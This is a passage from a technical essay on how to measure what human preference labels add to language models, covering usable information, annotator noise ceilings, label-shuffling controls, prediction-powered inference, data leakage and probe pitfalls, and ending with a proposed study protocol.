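Log loss has a weakness of its own, because it heavily penalizes overconfidence. If a model is always 90% confident but right only 60% of the time, lowering its confidence to 60% cuts its loss from 1.42 bits to 0.97. Without this correction, training on human labels could seem to add 0.45 bits per label when it had only made the model less overconfident.

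Trained reward models can be overconfident too. With the UltraFeedback dataset, Shen and colleagues found that the models' confidence was off by about 18 percentage points on average, and that reversing 30% of the labels cut the error to 9 points. Researchers should therefore correct the confidence of both models before comparing them, using a few hundred labels not used elsewhere in the test.

### Information that a particular model can use

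In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) argue that a measure of information should take the reader's limits into account. Their example is an encrypted message that contains the enemy's plans in full, which Shannon's theory counts as informative even if nobody can read it.

They start by choosing a family of predictors, V, such as all the versions of one neural network that training could produce. The remaining uncertainty about *Y* after seeing *X* is the log loss of the best predictor in that family:

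$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \min_{f \in V}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(Y \mid X)\big]$$

Usable information is the improvement over the best predictor that can't see *X*:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

If V contains every possible function, this quantity is Shannon's mutual information. For any realistic family of functions, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, because computation can make information usable. For example, decrypting a message gives its reader much more usable information without adding any Shannon information.

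In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to preference data. They trained T5-base, a small language model, to predict which of two Reddit comments had received more upvotes. The comments gave it 0.117 bits of usable information per label. The difference in length alone gave it 0.066 bits, more than half as much.

When T5 already had the length difference, the text added another 0.069 bits, for a total of 0.135. That is more than the 0.117 bits it got from the text alone, although anybody can work out the lengths by counting the words. T5 apparently couldn't count them well enough, so stating the answer helped. (Some of this small difference may just be variation between training runs.)

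T5 left almost 0.9 bits of each label unexplained, and a stronger model would probably explain more. These figures also measure how much the comments help a model predict the votes after it has trained on votes, rather than how much the votes add to a pretrained model. To measure the latter, researchers have to use the pretrained model as the predictor and compare its results with and without the votes.

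Neither version will be a perfect predictor. Let *e*₀ be the avoidable loss of the model without human labels and *e*₁ that of the model with them. Then

$$\hat I = I(D; L \mid M, X) + e_0 - e_1$$

A poor prompt raises *e*₀, so the estimate of what people added includes information that the model already had. Poor training raises *e*₁, so the estimate leaves out information that the labels contain. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and it means little without a description of the model, the prompt and the training.

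The test also needs enough examples. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of their estimates typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N examples, provided the family of predictors isn't too complex. As a rough guide, if the improvement varies from label to label with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, a test on 1,000 hidden labels has a margin of error of about 0.03 bits. Such a test can detect a gain of 0.15 bits but not one of 0.02.

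### How much of a label is noise?

Suppose a person has a settled preference between two responses but picks the other one 25% of the time, because they are tired or in a hurry. If either response was equally likely to be the one they prefer, their choice conveys

$$1 - h(0.25) = 1 - 0.81 = 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

about that preference, where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. This is the most a choice can convey at that level of noise, because a model that could already guess the preference has less to learn.

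The other 0.81 bits are the lowest average log loss that any predictor could achieve, even one that knew every settled preference. The 0.80 in the worked example is slightly lower, so either the noise there is just under 25% or something has gone wrong with the test.

Researchers can estimate the noise by asking people the same question twice. If a person departs from their preference with probability *e* each time, independently, their two choices match with probability

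$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

At a noise rate of 25%, a person who repeats a comparison would choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which people compared chatbot answers written with and without personal details it had stored about them. Ten participants came back after three days and repeated a total of 75 comparisons. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, which implies a noise rate of 20% and a limit of 0.28 bits per label. This figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With only 75 repeats, the noise rate could plausibly be from 12% to 31%, which puts the limit between about 0.1 and 0.5 bits per label.

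The highest accuracy a model could reach is usually above people's agreement rate, because comparing a model's prediction with a person's choice involves one noisy choice instead of two. A model that perfectly predicted these participants' settled preferences would match 80% of their choices.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* makes this mistake. Its experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the paper treats that figure as a practical upper bound for a model that reached 65.68%. It concludes that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. But the ceiling is 71.4% only if experts are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. If they are equally reliable on all pairs, the ceiling is about 83%, and the model has much more room to improve.

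When only a few people label the same pair, their votes tend to make opinion look more united than it is. If the population is evenly split on a pair, three annotators will still all agree a quarter of the time. Entropy calculated directly from their votes averages 0.69 bits, although the true value is 1 bit.

In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) examines how far this can distort a ceiling. The main dataset has about 3.4 annotators per text. Estimates of the share of a classifier's errors that were unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. A figure above 100% would mean that the classifier had exceeded the ceiling, so that estimate must be wrong. The only claim that passed every check was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable. Inoshita also calculates the ceiling from one half of the annotators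 and tests the classifier on the other half, because a ceiling calculated from the test labels can absorb their noise.

Most public preference datasets don't allow these checks. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that PRISM has only one participant per conversation and that HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave which score. MultiPref is an exception because two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each of its 10,461 comparisons.

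Asking twice also misses anything people do consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a repeat test. People can also react to the wording. One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Less consistent annotators also rated content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale, so their errors don't simply average out. The 0.19-bit limit assumes that departures are random, but in judgments like these they are partly systematic.

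### Changing only the labels

Prediction tests show what information the labels contain. To find out whether that information also affects the finished assistant, developers can train the assistant several times with the same prompts, responses and settings, changing only the labels. People who supplied none of the training labels then compare the resulting assistants.

| Human labels replaced with | What a worse assistant would show |
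|---|---|
| An AI judge's labels for the same pairs | People's choices contained something the judge's choices lacked |
| The same labels, shuffled | The assistant had learned from the content of the labels |
| A random tenth of the labels | The other nine-tenths were not all repetition |
| A written instruction | People's choices contained something the instruction left out |

Shuffling the labels across pairs is the easiest of these controls to run. Any improvement that remains must come from something other than people's judgments of those pairs, as Qwen's gains from coin-flip rewards did. A narrower version keeps each label with its pair and shuffles only the names of the people who gave the labels. If a personalised model does just as well with the wrong names, it hasn't learned anything about individuals.

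Training with different numbers of labels gives a learning curve. If the first hundred labels bring most of the improvement, people were probably supplying a short rule, and if improvement continues past ten thousand, they were probably supplying details. The curve also depends on the test. When Shen and colleagues tested reward models on hidden labels from the same dataset, doubling the training data brought the largest gains on SafeRLHF, averaging 2.4–4.7%. On RewardBench, more data often didn't help, and in one comparison 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. So extra labels can keep adding information about the annotators who made them without improving the reward model on other tests.

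The number of labels is only a rough measure of people's effort. In *Beyond Labels* (2026), a program learning to sort words by sentiment needed 1,310 simple labels to reach 75% accuracy, but only 468 answers when people also selected one word from a set of four. Each of these answers carried up to three bits instead of one and took an estimated 6.5 seconds instead of 4.4, so the total time people spent fell from about 95 minutes to 51.

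When a pretrained model given written instructions performs as well as one trained on human labels, the interpretation depends on whether the person who wrote the instructions had read the labels. If they had, the result shows only that a few sentences can summarize the labels; otherwise, it shows that someone could have told the model the same thing without collecting any. Either way, the information came from a person, so testing whether people were needed at all would require the pretrained model to write the instructions itself.

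### Many AI labels and a few human ones

These comparisons end with human ratings, which are expensive. Prediction-powered inference reduces the number needed by having an AI judge rate a large sample and using a small sample of human ratings to correct the judge's bias.

Suppose an AI judge prefers a new assistant to the old one in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. People rate another 400 comparisons and prefer the new assistant in 61% of them. The judge rates the same 400 and prefers it in 68%. The judge is therefore about 7 points too generous, and the corrected estimate is 70% − 7% = 63%. In symbols, with *s* for human verdicts and *s̃* for the judge's,

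$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde s_j)$$

This estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, but a bad judge can make it less precise than the human ratings alone. The usual remedy is to multiply the judge's verdicts by a number λ, which can be close to zero if the judge is useless. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), any fixed λ keeps the estimate unbiased, and a good choice of λ ensures that using the judge never reduces precision.

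The savings have a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that even with unlimited AI verdicts, *n* human labels can do the work of at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. The quantity 1 − ρ² is the share of the variation in human verdicts that a straight-line prediction from the judge's verdicts can't account for. It's another way to measure what is non-redundant, although only relative to that judge.

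Their main result is that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the answers of the model it is judging. In that case, an AI judge saves at most half of the human labels.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and an AI judge's verdicts on those answers are also right 90% of the time. A judge that approved every answer would reach that accuracy and still be useless. The most helpful judge with that accuracy rejects every wrong answer but also one in nine right answers, so half of the answers it rejects are right. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels (ρ²) is then about 0.44. With this judge, 1,000 human labels are as informative as at most 1,800 would be without it, and adding a million more AI verdicts would not raise that limit.

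The factor of two depends on several assumptions:

- Each human verdict is a simple yes or no. The judge's verdicts are too, although Dorner and colleagues extend the result to judges that give probabilities, for prediction-powered inference only.
- People label a random sample.
- The estimate has to be right on average, and the method uses only the verdicts, without modelling which prompts the judge finds hard.
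- The judge agrees with the true verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the model being judged is right.

The last assumption fails when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A judge that made half as many mistakes as the model could save up to a factor of four. Choosing which items people label might also help, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most current methods assume a sampling scheme set in advance. In Dorner and colleagues' main tests, on multiple-choice questions and chat comparisons, the factor stayed below two, and often well below, except when strong judges evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

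The theorem often doesn't apply to preference comparisons, because a model that wins half its comparisons scores only 50%, and most judges agree with people more often than that. But using a judge can still reduce the number of human votes needed only slightly. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of 39,716 comparisons between language models. If its mistakes favour neither side, ρ² is about 0.13, and adding its predictions to 1,000 human votes gives an estimate about as precise as 1,160 human votes alone. Noise in people's choices also limits the reduction. If voters depart from their settled preferences 20% of the time, even a judge that predicted all those preferences correctly would only make 1,000 votes as precise as about 1,560.

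These limits apply to estimating an average, such as a win rate, but not to training, where AI labels can replace all the new human labels and still produce an assistant that people like.

### Ways to get the wrong answer

Leaked data can distort the estimate in either direction. If a model was pretrained on the hidden labels, it can predict some of them from memory, and people's contribution looks smaller than it is. HH-RLHF has been public since 2022, so it could be in the pretraining data of most recent models. If the hidden pairs also appear among the training labels, people's contribution looks larger than it is.

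Developers usually look for leaks by searching for identical runs of words or characters. Lambert gives a run of 50 characters as an example. He notes that models have also trained on test problems with only the numbers changed, which such a search can miss. Leaks between preference datasets and tests seem to be common. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) found overlaps with RewardBench in several widely used datasets, including its own. Removing the overlapping pairs cut its training set from 80,000 pairs to 77,000, and the reward models' scores went up. A leak therefore doesn't always inflate a score, so subtracting a standard correction wouldn't work. The safest course is to collect new labels after the model's pretraining cutoff.

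Another problem is that the baseline may already have learned from human feedback. If it is an assistant trained with RLHF, the test measures only what new annotators add to the earlier feedback. A developer may well want to know that before paying for more labels, but measuring what human feedback adds to pretraining requires a base model as the baseline.

Similar problems arise when an AI model judges the finished assistants. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that most AI judges strongly favoured models trained on data the judges had generated. A judge from the same family as the AI labeler therefore shouldn't decide whether human or AI labels worked better.

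Weak prompts make human feedback seem to add more than it does. A base model may fail to predict preferences because it hasn't understood the task, and on Alpaca a single example with a random label fixed most of that problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge with a plain prompt predicted 59.6% of people's strong preferences, while a predictor trained on other participants' choices predicted 72.8%. If each was equally confident in all its predictions, the human labels reduced the loss by about 0.13 bits, close to the figure in the invented example. But the AI judge also chose answers that used stored personal details much more often than people did. Telling it in one sentence that people are often indifferent to such details might have removed part of the gap.

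Researchers who choose prompts by testing them on human labels are also using human information. Keeping the best of eight prompts adds at most three bits, but Mao and colleagues point out that so few bits can still make a large difference to the score.

Some researchers use a probe instead of prompts to read preferences from a model's internal activity. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, did this with Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped transformer that runs the same layers four times for every token. A small network reading this activity identified the reply people preferred in 64.7% of HH-RLHF pairs, a figure corrected from the 95.2% reported in the paper's first version.

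The original test always put the preferred reply first, and the network had learned to favour whichever reply came first. When Kirin repeated the test, the network got 94.9% right in the original order and 19.2% with the order reversed. The corrected figure averages the network's scores over both orders. Assuming equal confidence in every prediction, the mistake made the network seem to extract 0.72 bits of information per label instead of 0.06.

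The first version included a check for order effects, but it missed a constant bonus for the first reply. Kirin swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, as they should, with a correlation of −0.94. The check couldn't detect the bonus because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

Simpler probes in the same project had other faults. One scored 84.5% because its test set contained mirror images of its training examples. Keeping each example and its mirror image in the same set lowered the score to about 61%. The second version of the paper fixed that problem but cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ. This made 615 of 8,000 pairs identical, and the program counted all of them as mistakes, so the reported 56.5% was four to five points too low.

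Even a sound probe doesn't show what a model could predict without human labels. Kirin's linear probe was trained on 32,000 human comparisons, so its accuracy depends on both what Ouro represents and what the probe learned from those comparisons.

### A protocol

A research group with a base model and a budget for about 16,000 human judgments could run the following study.

1. Define the group of people whose preferences the study is about. Choose a base model whose pretraining data has already ended, and write down in advance how large a gain would count as important.
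2. Ask 400 people to compare 25 pairs of new responses each. Make the responses vary in content as well as style. Record who made each choice, and keep the data offline.
3. A few days later, ask everyone to repeat three of their comparisons with the order reversed. Add some pairs of identical responses to catch people who aren't paying attention, a design that *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) also uses. The 1,200 repeats give the noise rate and the floor for log loss.
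4. Keep 100 people's choices for the main test and 20 people's for choosing prompts and correcting confidence. From each of the other 280 people, hide five choices for a second test. That leaves 5,600 labels for training. No prompt should appear in more than one of these sets.
5. Try eight prompts on the untrained base model, including some with randomly labelled examples, and keep the best. Give this baseline as much effort as the trained models get, and score every pair in both orders.
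6. Train copies of the model on 100, 1,000 and all 5,600 human labels. Train others on the base model's own labels for the same pairs, on a finished assistant's labels, and on shuffled human labels. Give another untrained copy a written instruction. Repeat each training run several times.
7. Compare the log losses on the main test. Calculate margins of error by resampling whole people, because one person's choices resemble each other. If a model scores below the noise floor, or shuffled labels beat the baseline, look for a leak before believing anything else.
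8. Give the trained model each person's earlier choices and run the second test, then repeat it with the names shuffled. If the loss is 0.74 bits with the right names and 0.80 with the wrong ones, about 0.06 bits per label are information about individuals.
9. Train one assistant on each of the four kinds of label and one on the written instruction. Ask new people to compare the assistant trained on human labels with each of the other four. About 1,000 ratings for each comparison, or 4,000 in all, give a margin of error of three percentage points. An AI judge from an unrelated family can narrow that a little through prediction-powered inference.
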